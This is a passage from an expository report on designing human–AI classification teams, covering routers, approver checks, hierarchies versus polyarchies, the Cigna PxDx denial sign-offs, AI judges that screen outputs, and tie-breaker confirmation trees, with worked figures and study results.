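A team whose router is trained for accuracy can be unfair even when its human is fair. Mozannar and Sontag combined a classifier for abusive tweets with a simulated human who was equally accurate on tweets in African-American English and on other tweets. The classifier's rate of wrongly flagging harmless tweets was 23 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. This gap was 3 points for the human and 45 for the team under the two-model method. With another simulated human, who made more mistakes on the other tweets, the team's gap was 15 points. A service therefore has to measure disparities in the final labels, because it can't predict them from the human's or the classifier's record alone.

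A router can also change how well the human works. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) begin *Too Much of the Same* by showing that the mix of cases a person receives can be very lopsided. They tested three ways of choosing cases, including a plain confidence threshold, on chest X-rays. Only 3.2% of the training images showed a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. When the system handed 10% of all images to the person, these included 38% to 48% of the images with a pneumothorax.

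The researchers then asked 226 people to each sort 150 galaxy images into smooth and non-smooth. One group saw equal numbers of the two, one saw 90% smooth images and one saw 90% non-smooth images. All the images came from the same two pools, and nobody received feedback.

People did worse on whichever class was common. They correctly classified 72% of smooth images when the classes were balanced, 62% when most images were smooth, and 79% when few were. The group that saw mostly smooth images correctly classified 86% of the rare non-smooth ones. This is the reverse of the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss the rare class.

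Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers. In the skewed groups, people who switched after a longer run were more likely to be wrong. This fits the explanation, but the analysis was exploratory.

People labelled 75% of all images correctly in the balanced group and 65% to 66% in the skewed groups. The statistical test found no significant effect of the mix on its own, only an effect that depended on the class of the image. These results are compatible because the loss on the common class and the gain on the rare one nearly cancel out if both classes count equally. In the group that saw mostly smooth images, accuracy was 62% on smooth images and 86% on the rare class, which averages to 74%. But a service that counts every wrong label would see accuracy fall by about ten points, since most of the cases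 it hands over belong to the common class.

The best rule assumes that the human's chance of being right on a case doesn't depend on which other cases she receives, so a service should measure her accuracy again once the router is running. Pesenti and colleagues also suggest warning people that the mix of cases may be uneven. *Who Should Do What?* models people who adjust their effort to the AI's accuracy, so a better AI can alter the human's error rate even if the mix stays the same.

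## Approver models, in which one party checks the other's label

In the designs described so far, whoever receives a case decides its label. An approver model adds a second party, who accepts or rejects the proposed label. A human can approve an AI's labels, as when a moderator confirms each deletion the AI proposes. An AI can check a human's labels, as the safety net in PRAIM did when it alerted radiologists to suspicious mammograms they had just cleared. An AI judge, a model that assesses another model's output, can also screen the labels before a human reviews them.

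### Checking positives or checking negatives

A service can ask an approver to check only the positive labels or only the negative ones. The first option leaves false negatives uncorrected, and the second leaves false positives.

Suppose the first party marks 90% of the positive items as positive (its sensitivity) and 10% of the negative items as positive (its false positive rate). The approver has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, and the two make their errors independently.

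If the approver checks only positives, a case is labelled positive only when both parties call it positive. The rates multiply, giving a sensitivity of 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% and a false positive rate of 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5%. If she checks only negatives, a case is labelled positive when either party calls it positive. She catches 80% of the 10% of positives that the first party missed, which raises sensitivity to 98%. She also adds false alarms on 5% of the 90% of negatives that the first party had cleared, which raises the false positive rate to 14.5%.

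The next table applies these rates to 1,000 cases, of which 100 are truly positive.

| Arrangement | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Missed positives | False positives | Cases the approver reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First party alone | 90% | 10% | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| Approver checks positives | 72% | 0.5% | 28 | 4.5 | 180 |
| Approver checks negatives | 98% | 14.5% | 2 | 130.5 | 820 |
| Approver checks every label | 80% | 5% | 20 | 45 | 1,000 |

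Checking negatives prevents 26 more misses than checking positives but causes 126 more false alarms. Ignoring reading time, checking negatives is better if a miss is at least five times as bad as a false alarm.

In the last row, the approver judges every case from scratch and her verdict always stands, so the first party's label makes no difference. That label can help only if she treats it as evidence.

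These results also depend on the independence assumption. If the approver called a case positive only when the first party had also done so, checking negatives would change no labels, and checking positives would produce her own rates of 80% and 5%.

### Hierarchies and polyarchies

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984) compares the same two arrangements as ways of choosing projects. In a hierarchy, a lower bureau forwards the projects it accepts to a higher bureau, which must also accept them. In a polyarchy, two firms decide separately, and a project that one rejects can go to the other. If each bureau or firm accepts a given project with probability p, the hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability p(2 − p).

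A polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones, unless the screening is perfect or always wrong. In a market, another firm may take up a profitable idea that the first rejected, whereas an idea that a single agency rejects goes unused.

Let α be the share of good projects, each of which earns x₁, while each bad one loses x₂. If a screen accepts good projects with probability p₁ and bad ones with probability p₂, the polyarchy earns more when

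p₁(1 − p₁) · αx₁ > p₂(1 − p₂) · (1 − α)x₂

When good and bad projects are equally common and the stakes are equal, this reduces to p₁ + p₂ < 1. In classification, p₁ is the sensitivity and p₂ the false positive rate. Take two equally skilled checkers with 100 positives and 100 negatives to label:

| Each checker's sensitivity and false positive rate | Sum | Errors if the second checks positives | Errors if the second checks negatives |
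|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 10% | 0.80 | 52 | 28 |
| 95% and 20% | 1.15 | about 14 | about 36 |

A second check should cover the negatives if the first checker seldom labels a case positive, and the positives if the first checker does so readily. When positives are rare, checking the negatives is worthwhile only if a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, extended the analysis to committees and to the cost of each further evaluation.

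An AI gives a service another way to adjust its mix of errors. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) points out that training people to make a particular mix may be hard, whereas engineers can choose the mix for a model. If a person will check every positive, the service can set the AI to flag cases liberally and rely on that person to remove the false alarms.

### Alerts that the human can reject

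When an AI checks a person's labels, it can read every case at little extra cost, and the person has to look again only where it disagrees. The AI usually doesn't overrule them, so its mistakes in checking negatives are less likely to become errors in the final labels.

Suppose the first party in the earlier example is a human and the AI checks the cases she cleared. Per 1,000 cases, the AI raises 8 correct alerts and about 40 wrong ones. If she accepts every alert, her sensitivity rises from 90% to 98% and her false positive rate from 10% to 14.5%. If she accepts half of the correct alerts and a fifth of the wrong ones, her sensitivity rises to 94% and her false positive rate to 10.9%.

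In this example she should reject five alerts in six, so a high rejection rate isn't in itself a sign of stubbornness. The radiologists in PRAIM also rejected many alerts. Judging whether they were right would require knowing how many of the rejected alerts pointed to a cancer.

### When approval removes more errors than it adds

An approver corrects some wrong labels and spoils some correct ones. Let a be the AI's accuracy, d the share of its errors that she catches and corrects, and v the share of its correct labels that she overturns. Approval lowers the total number of errors when

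d(1 − a) > v · a

The left side is the share of all cases that she fixes, and the right side is the share that she breaks. An approver who catches 40% of errors and overturns 2% of correct labels has these effects on 1,000 cases:

| AI's accuracy | Errors before | Errors caught | Correct labels overturned | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 80 | 16 | 136 |
| 90% | 100 | 40 | 18 | 78 |
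| 95% | 50 | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| 99% | 10 | 4 | about 20 | about 26 |

Her corrections and her mistakes cancel out when the AI is about 95.2% accurate, because the AI's odds of being right, a/(1 − a), then equal her ratio d/v of 20. With a 99% accurate AI, she would leave about 20 errors even if she caught all ten of the AI's errors. To reduce the number of errors while catching 40% of the AI's, she would have to overturn no more than about 4 correct labels in 1,000.

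Approval can still be worthwhile if the errors she catches are worse than the ones she introduces. In the last row, she fixes 4 errors and introduces about 20, so each error she fixes would have to be about five times as harmful as each one she introduces. This is plausible if she only checks proposals to close someone's account, because wrongly closing an account may do much more damage than wrongly leaving it open for another day.

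As the AI improves and errors become rarer, both d and v will probably fall, because the low-prevalence effect tends to lower both. If they fell to 20% and 0.1% with the 99% accurate AI, then in 1,000 readings the approver would correct two wrong labels and make one correct label wrong. The service would pay for 1,000 readings to reduce the number of errors by one.

Approval helps more where the AI is unsure. In the earlier example of delegation by confidence, the AI was right on 98% of 800 statements and 60% of the other 200, making 96 errors in all. An approver who corrects 40% of wrong labels and wrongly changes 2% of right ones would reduce the total to about 76 if she checked every statement. If she checked only the 200 the AI was unsure about, the total would fall to about 66, because checking the other 800 would introduce more errors than it fixed.

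### Who should check last

Some services have several checkers in a row. In *Optimal Integration*, Zhong shows that the ratio d/v determines their best order, with the highest-ratio checker last.

For example, a bold checker and a cautious one might review the same 1,000 labels in turn, 100 of which are wrong. The bold checker catches 80% of errors but overturns 4% of correct labels, a ratio of 20. The cautious checker catches 40% and overturns 0.5%, a ratio of 80. If the bold checker goes first, 56 errors remain after her review and about 38 after the cautious checker's. In the reverse order, about 50 remain after both reviews.

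The order matters because nobody can repair the errors that the last checker introduces. Moving the bold checker from last to first lowers the error rate by the bold checker's v times the cautious checker's d, minus the cautious checker's v times the bold checker's d. Here that is 0.04 × 0.4 − 0.005 × 0.8 = 0.012, or 12 errors per 1,000 labels, whatever the initial error rate. The cautious checker therefore belongs last, even though she removes only 18 errors there and the bold checker removes 44 going first.

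*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) predicted that this rule would put humans last, given the state of AI at the time. If an AI introduced fewer new errors than the human for each error it corrected, the AI would go last instead.

### Automation bias and needless overrides

Automation bias lowers d, because an approver who trusts the AI too much catches fewer of its errors. In-Mind's overview of the psychology, *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, cites a 2001 flight simulation in which faulty advice led experienced pilots to make dangerous decisions, and a 2004 study in which faulty computer output led radiologists to miss cancers. The photograph experiment by Fügener, Walzner and Gupta shows the same pattern with a more modern classifier. People did worse with the AI's label than without it on photographs where its score was low.

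Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, describe how this could happen in breast screening. During a busy session, the AI marks nothing on a mammogram, so the radiologist signs it off as negative without looking closely and misses a small tumour. In another scenario, a radiologist notices something suspicious but drops the concern because the AI gave the lesion a low score. These scenarios are illustrations and don't indicate how often radiologists make such mistakes.

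Reading speed can be a misleading measure of attention. The radiologists in PRAIM read examinations faster when the AI had tagged them as normal. They may have looked less carefully, or the tagged images may have been easier to read. They still recalled some of the women with tagged examinations for further tests, so they weren't accepting the tag automatically.

The opposite fault raises v. In-Mind argues that this has become the bigger problem as AI has improved, and describes it with the German word *verschlimmbessern*, which means to make something worse by trying to improve it. In one study of lung cancer on CT scans, experienced radiologists were right about 60% of the time and the AI 80%, but radiologists working with the AI did worse than the AI alone. In-Mind reports the same pattern in baggage screening, face matching and the detection of fake reviews. *An Economy of AI Agents*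 adds a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, in which the AI got better results deciding alone than in combination with people.

In-Mind suggests three reasons. People who are responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, they underestimate the AI even after seeing its accuracy figures, and they trust advice more when they think it comes from a human. The studies generally found that people did better with the AI than without it, so whether the AI "helped" depends on the baseline.

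Telling approvers to be more suspicious is unlikely to solve either problem, because it would tend to raise both d and v. If d rose from 40% to 60% and v from 2% to 3%, errors per 1,000 labels would stay at about 49 with a 95% accurate AI and rise from about 26 to about 34 with a 99% accurate AI. Approvers have to get better at telling wrong labels from right ones, and they need time and information to do that.

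### Signing off 300,000 denials

In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described an approval step at the American health insurer Cigna. Its PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", lists certain tests and treatments along with the diagnoses that justify them. If a doctor bills for a listed test or treatment and the diagnosis doesn't match, the software flags the claim for refusal, and one of Cigna's own doctors signs the refusal.

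If "refuse" is the positive label, this is a check on positives. It should protect patients, because Cigna refuses to pay only if the software and the doctor both choose that label. But according to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors signed refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

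At 1.2 seconds each, approving 300,000 refusals took 100 hours. At five minutes each, it would have taken 25,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for nearly 80 doctors. An approver who doesn't open the file has almost no chance of catching a wrongful refusal, so d is close to zero. She also won't overturn many correct refusals. The decisions are roughly those the software would have made alone, but they carry a doctor's name, which affects who is blamed when a refusal turns out to be wrong.

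The savings depended on this speed. According to former executives, an ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims without question. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per refusal, which is less than a conventional review could have cost.

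Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid. Appeals would reveal few wrongful refusals, since a Cigna document estimated that only 5% of people would appeal.

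Doctors can catch errors when they open the file. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, who reviewed cases for Cigna for nearly 15 years. She found the wrong name, body part or disease in files that nurses had handled. In one case, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn baby, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Cigna would almost certainly have refused the request if Day had not corrected the error. She said her bosses told her to work faster.

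### Cigna's reply and the lawsuit

Cigna (2023) accused the media of misrepresenting PxDx, which it describes as a way to pay doctors faster. In a longer statement, Cigna says it uses the process for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it automatically pays 94% of the claims involved, and that refusals make up less than 1% of all its claims. According to Cigna, the review takes place after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. Doctors can resubmit a refused claim with a corrected code, and most patients face no extra cost, it says. Cigna also says the software only matches codes and uses no algorithms or AI, and that its medical directors review the claims where the codes don't match.

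The 94% figure measures how often the codes match, not whether the refusals were correct. If the same percentage applied in those two months of 2022, the 300,000 refusals came from about 5 million claims. Cigna is probably right that PxDx isn't AI in the modern sense, but the same sign-off would be just as weak if a language model proposed the refusals. The main dispute is over what the medical directors did when they "reviewed" a claim.

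Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. The health plans at issue require a medical director to decide whether care is medically necessary, which Cigna read as allowing an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held that this reading conflicts with the plain language of the plan, and it allowed the claim that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members. It also wrote that, on the patients' account, doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the algorithm.

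At that stage a court generally has to assume the allegations are true, so the ruling didn't establish how Cigna's doctors worked. Cigna also won part of the argument, because the court found no genuine dispute over its evidence that PxDx had not handled the claims of three of the six plaintiffs.

The case hasn't reached trial. Two named plaintiffs remain after the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026). On 30 October 2026 they asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). Under the timetable both sides proposed in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna would respond by 11 January 2027 and the plaintiffs would reply by 15 March. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the two sides were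 sharing witness interviews with a similar case in Connecticut.

### AI judges and the rework trap

Cigna's doctors had far more proposals to sign than they could read. A service with this problem can have an AI judge screen work before its reviewers see it. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *When to Screen, When to Bypass*, model this arrangement as a network of queues. AI workers produce outputs, and a router sends each one either to the judge or straight to a human. The judge forwards what it accepts to the human and returns the rest to the workers. A task is finished only when a human approves it, and anything the human rejects also goes back to the workers. The aim is to finish as many tasks as possible with limited numbers of workers, judges and humans.

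The judge makes two kinds of error. It can accept a bad output, which the human still has to read and reject, or reject a good one, which means a worker has to redo the task unnecessarily.

How useful the judge is depends heavily on which resource is scarce. As a simplified example, suppose the fact-checking AI writes a verdict with sources for each statement, and 70% of its verdicts are good, including those it writes on a second attempt. The judge rejects 80% of bad verdicts and 20% of good ones, and the human makes no mistakes. Of 100 verdicts, the judge passes 56 good ones and 6 bad ones. The human therefore reads 62 verdicts instead of 100, but 56 statements are finished instead of 70.

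| Hourly capacity | Finished without the judge | Finished if the judge screens everything | Best arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans read 100, AI can write 200 | 70 | 90 | Screen everything: 90 |
| Humans read 100, AI can write 130 | 70 | 73 | Screen about 61%: 80 |
| Humans read 200, AI can write 100 | 70 | 56 | Screen nothing: 70 |

In the first row, human time is scarce and the AI has plenty of capacity to redo rejected work. In the last row, the human could read everything, so the judge only creates extra work for the AI. In the middle row, it is best for the judge to screen 79 of the 130 verdicts and for the other 51 to go directly to the human, even if the judge has time for all of them. Screening more would leave the human with spare time while the AI rewrote good verdicts.

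Lin and Zhang derive exact capacity thresholds for these changes. They also conclude that when the judge is the bottleneck, the service should use all of the judge's capacity and send the overflow directly to humans. In their simulations, a policy based on these rules finished considerably more tasks than always screening or never screening.

When tasks differ, the best use of the judge can also depend on whether humans or workers are scarce. A judge may be strict on some tasks, rejecting nearly all bad outputs but also many good ones, and lenient on others. If humans are scarce, the judge is best used on the tasks where it is strict, because nearly every output that reaches the human will be worth reviewing. If workers are scarce, it is best used where it is lenient, because it will cause less rework. Between these extremes, a mixture of the two approaches can finish more tasks than either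 alone. A service therefore can't decide whether to use a judge from its error rates alone.

The model measures throughput, so a service also has to check how screening affects accuracy. In the example, the judge reduces the share of bad verdicts among those reaching the human from 30% to about 10% (6 in 62). The low-prevalence effect suggests that she would then miss a larger share of the bad ones. These 6 may also be harder to spot, since the judge has already missed them. If the judge shares the fact-checking AI's blind spots, as models from different companies often do, it will pass the errors that the AI makes most consistently, and only the human will be able to catch them.

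## Independent judgements with a tie-breaker

In the last of the seven designs, a human and an AI label each case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their label is final. Otherwise, a second human decides. *The hybrid confirmation tree* is named after this rule.

When there are only two possible labels, the second human must agree with either the first human or the AI. The final label is therefore the majority view of the three, and at least one person has chosen it.

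### Accuracy and cost

Let a be the AI's accuracy and b the accuracy of each human. If all three make their errors independently, the tree's accuracy is

ab + [a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b] · b

The first term is the chance that the first human and the AI are both right. The bracket is the chance that they disagree, in which case the second human has to be right. Every case needs one human judgement, and a disagreement needs a second, so the average number of human judgements per case is 1 plus the bracket.

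If the humans are right on 75% of statements and the AI on 80%, 1,000 statements come out like this:

| First human and AI | Statements | Final labels that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 600 | 600 |
| Only the AI right | 200 | 150 |
| Only the human right | 150 | 112.5 |
| Both wrong | 50 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 862.5 |

The tree reaches 86.25% accuracy with 1.35 human judgements per case. A human majority vote, with a third person called only when the first two disagree, reaches 84.4% and needs 2.375 judgements per case. The tree saves labour because the AI replaces one of the first two voters, and it is more accurate because this AI is better than the person it replaces. If the AI were 75% accurate, the tree would match the vote's accuracy and still save one human judgement per case.

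The tree is more accurate than the AI alone only if the AI is less than 90% accurate. The tree overturns the AI's label only when both humans oppose it, so together the humans act like an approver who catches 56.25% of the AI's errors and overturns 6.25% of its correct labels. With an AI that is 95% accurate, the tree would be right on 91.9% of statements.

The order of the two humans affects how many statements each one reads, but not the accuracy. If one of them is an expert who is right 90% of the time, the tree reaches 91.5% accuracy whether she goes first or breaks ties. She reads every statement if she goes first, but only 35% of them as the tie-breaker.

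### Shared mistakes pass as agreement

The tie-breaker never sees the 50 statements that the first human and the AI both get wrong. There will be more than 50 if the two tend to make mistakes on the same statements.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* models the overlap by assuming that the AI and the second human each match the first human's answer on some share of cases and otherwise answer independently. It measures the result with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two parties agree only as often as their accuracies imply and 1 when they always agree. Putting the same accuracies of 75% and 80% into its formulas gives these results:

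| Kappa, human and AI | Kappa, human and human | Wrong labels that both agree on, per 1,000 | Human judgements per case | Tree | Three-person vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 1.35 | 86.3% | 84.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 85 | 1.28 | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 85 | 1.28 | 79.8% | 77.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | about 138 | 1.18 | 80.5% | 81.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | about 138 | 1.18 | 78.4% | 77.3% |

In the last row, the tree does worse than the AI alone, which is right 80% of the time. The human vote wins only in the fourth row, which is unlikely in practice because people usually resemble each other more than they resemble an AI.

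When the two judges make more of the same errors, the design also looks better than it is. Between the first and last rows of the table, the disagreement rate halves from 35% to 17.5%, so the service spends less on tie-breakers, but its accuracy falls by eight points. The error rate among agreed labels rises from 7.7% to 16.7%, which the service can detect only by relabelling a random sample of the agreed cases.

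A service can add to the overlap by showing the first human the AI's answer. If she copies that answer in some cases, her agreement carries less information, as in the lower rows of the table.

### Six sets of past decisions

*The hybrid confirmation tree* also applies the rule to six existing datasets in which people and an AI had labelled the same cases:

| Task | Cases | People | Gain over the three-person vote, in points |
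|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, images taken with a dermatoscope | 100 | 157 | 10.4 |
| Skin cancer, other photographs | 100 | 145 | 8.5 |
| Deepfake videos | 54 | 132 | 7.9 |
| Whether a defendant would be rearrested | 1,000 | 400 | 2.3 |
| World events, Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 52 | 111 | 10.4 |
| World events, ForecastBench | 422 | 500 | 4.5 |

The tree needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements than the vote, and it was more accurate than majority votes of 15 people. However, the AI alone was more accurate than the tree in all six datasets. The results therefore support using an AI in place of one human voter, but they are not examples of complementarity. Adding humans would have reduced accuracy for an organisation that could let the AI decide alone, while an organisation that needs a person involved in every label would have gained accuracy over its human vote and saved labour.

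Better AI widens this gap. In the worked example, each extra point of AI accuracy adds only 0.375 points to the tree's accuracy, because two humans who agree can still outvote the AI. The ForecastBench data used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, and the gap would probably be wider with a current model.

### Moving the AI's threshold

In the tree, the AI's score threshold for calling a case positive also sets the balance between false positives and false negatives in the final labels.

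Suppose half of the cases are positive, each human marks 75% of the positive cases and 25% of the negative cases as positive, and all errors are independent. The AI's rates at the three middle thresholds are invented for illustration.

| AI's threshold | AI's sensitivity / false positive rate | Tree's sensitivity | Tree's false positive rate | Human judgements per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest: marks everything positive | 100% / 100% | 93.8% | 43.8% | 1.50 |
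| Low | 95% / 40% | 91.9% | 21.3% | 1.36 |
| Middle | 80% / 20% | 86.3% | 13.8% | 1.35 |
| High | 50% / 4% | 75.0% | 7.8% | 1.39 |
| Highest: marks everything negative | 0% / 0% | 56.3% | 6.3% | 1.50 |

At the lowest threshold, one human's positive label is enough to classify a case as positive, which makes the tree a polyarchy. At the highest, both humans must label it positive, as in a hierarchy. The service can set the threshold anywhere between these extremes, depending on which kind of error does more harm.

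The three-person vote has only one setting, with a sensitivity of 84.4% and a false positive rate of 15.6%. The tree's middle setting has a higher sensitivity and a lower false positive rate. In each of the six datasets, at least one threshold beat the human vote on both kinds of error.

### Tie-breakers compared with AI advice

In a more common arrangement, one person sees the AI's recommendation and then decides. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this arrangement with the tree on ten datasets containing 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths found in colonoscopies, judging news headlines and spotting fake hotel reviews.

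The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, but 1,983 of the 3,220 cases came from one dataset on rearrest, where the gain was large. The simple average over the ten datasets was about 3.4 points. The 95% interval for the gain included zero in four of them.

The two arrangements handle disagreements differently:

| When a person and the AI disagree | Person with AI advice is right | Tie-breaker is right |
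|---|---|---|
| The AI is right (21% of all cases) | 34% | 71% |
| The AI is wrong (13% of all cases) | 80% | 47% |

People who receive advice mostly keep their own answer, whether or not the advice is good, whereas a tie-breaker has no earlier answer to defend. Based on the figures in the table, the disagreements in every 1,000 cases end with about 210 correct labels if a tie-breaker settles them and 175 if people receive advice. The tie-breaker does better overall because the AI is right in most disagreements. When the AI is wrong, the tie-breaker does slightly worse than a coin toss, which suggests that these cases are hard for people too. A service mainly worried about the AI's mistakes might therefore prefer to use the AI as an adviser.

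The tree also requires between 1.20 and 1.49 human judgements per case, compared with one in the adviser arrangement. Its performance depends on the tie-breaker. In the five datasets where the same people worked with and without advice, the least accurate third did 17 points better in a tree than with AI advice when the tie-breaker was highly accurate, but one point worse when the tie-breaker was as weak as they were.

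Berger and colleagues then compared the tree with AI that gave explanations, using 50,390 further decisions. The tree did better in 11 of 16 conditions, about equally well in two and worse in three. However, in three of the 11, people had seen material such as highlighted words but not the AI's recommended label. Of the other eight, only the condition with dermatologists had a 95% interval that excluded zero.

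All three defeats came from the hotel reviews, where people working alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. People who are almost guessing can't reliably break ties. The formula gives the tree an accuracy of only about 70% here, so people could beat it by following the AI's advice more often.

Cabitza and colleagues found the same limit in four medical studies, using simulated trees:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Advice shown with the case | Own answer first, then advice | Tree |
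|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 84% | 77% | 87% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | – | 88% | 89% |
| Endoscopy | 77% | 82% | – | 80% | 85% |
| Electrocardiograms | 54% | 70% | 82% | 66% | 63% |

The tree performed best in three studies, although its one-point lead on the X-rays could be due to chance. In these three studies it also beat the AI alone, probably because the people and the AI were about equally accurate. On the electrocardiograms, where people were only a little better than chance, the tree did worse than both forms of advice and the AI alone.

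### What stored decisions leave out

These analyses simulated the tie-breaker using answers that people had given alone. Wherever the first person and the AI disagreed, the researchers used a second person's stored answer to the same case. This accounts for disputed cases being harder, but it can't show how people behave when they are actually breaking ties. A live tie-breaker knows that each case is disputed and sees an unusual mix of cases, which can change her accuracy, as the galaxy experiment showed. The first person may also take less care when she knows that an AI is labelling the same case.

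Sometimes the records contain no arbitration decision for a disagreement. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* (2023) replaced one of two radiologists with an AI, which created new disagreements that had never gone to arbitration. The study therefore simulated an arbitrator with about the same sensitivity and specificity as the real ones.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used real arbitrators instead. They took past mammograms from two English centres, kept the first reader's original decision and replaced the second reader with Google's AI. Then 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrated. They could see both earlier opinions, unlike the tie-breakers in the stored data.

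One centre sent only disagreements to arbitration, as in the tree. The AI halved screening readings there, from 46,038 to 23,019, but arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still have fallen by 36%. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* similarly reports 46% fewer screening readings and 60% more arbitration readings.

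Across both centres, final accuracy was about the same as with two human readers. But arbitration removed most of the AI's advantage on cancers diagnosed between screening rounds. Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had flagged 32% of these cancers, compared with 15% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 9% and 6%.

In all, the arbitrators overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI. They also overruled 2,307 of its 3,124 false recalls, so they were usually right to overrule it. Even among the correct recalls, the AI had marked the wrong place for 36 of the 84 women whose cancer had a recorded location.

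Readers may also treat an opinion differently because it comes from an AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists review marks that either an AI or another radiologist had made on mammograms from 220 women. When the first readings were equally correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the first reading came from the AI. Knowing whether the first reader was an AI or a person raised the share of errors the radiologists corrected, from 13.6% to 19.1%. Stored answers from people who saw no other opinion can't show either effect.

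*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) provides some evidence on the workload in live screening. Senior readers carried out an additional arbitration of 1,345 examinations that the AI had flagged. They recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. About 90% of these extra readings took no longer than a routine one. In a simulation with a higher threshold, the AI would have flagged 896 examinations and still caught 10 of the 11 cancers.

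## How much of the AI's assessment to show the human

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 that measured humans alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

Each difference is expressed as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. This makes results from different scales comparable. A g of 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

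| Humans and AI together, compared with | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better party alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better party, when choosing from fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better party, when creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better party, when that was the human | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better party, when that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

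AI advice therefore improved people's performance, but on average the person and the AI together still did worse than the better of the two alone. The third row is the relevant one for classification. Results varied widely between experiments. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

The last two rows show the sharpest contrast, and one pair of tasks illustrates it. The same AI accuracy, interface and pool of participants produced opposite results:

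| Task | Humans alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone suggests that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust the AI. The bird result fits this, because under the earlier formula for a person with AI advice, which assumes independent errors, people could reach 90% only by accepting at least 65% of the correct advice they needed and at most 22% of the misleading advice. The hotel result requires no such skill, since people who accepted 60% of the correct advice and 40% of the misleading advice would score 69%.

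### Later evidence and a reply

The average loss may depend on when the studies were done. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023. But newer systems have not removed the loss. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) uses AI agents to find experiments on generative AI and extract their results, and is updated as new papers appear. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI did better than people alone (g = +0.53), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35).

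The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because few researchers measure the AI alone. It shrinks to −0.20 without eight outliers. Results were better where humans and AI divided the work, for example by taking different subtasks, although those experiments may also have differed in other ways. A meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies, which *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises, similarly found that AI generally helped clinicians, but that the two together did better than either alone less often than expected.

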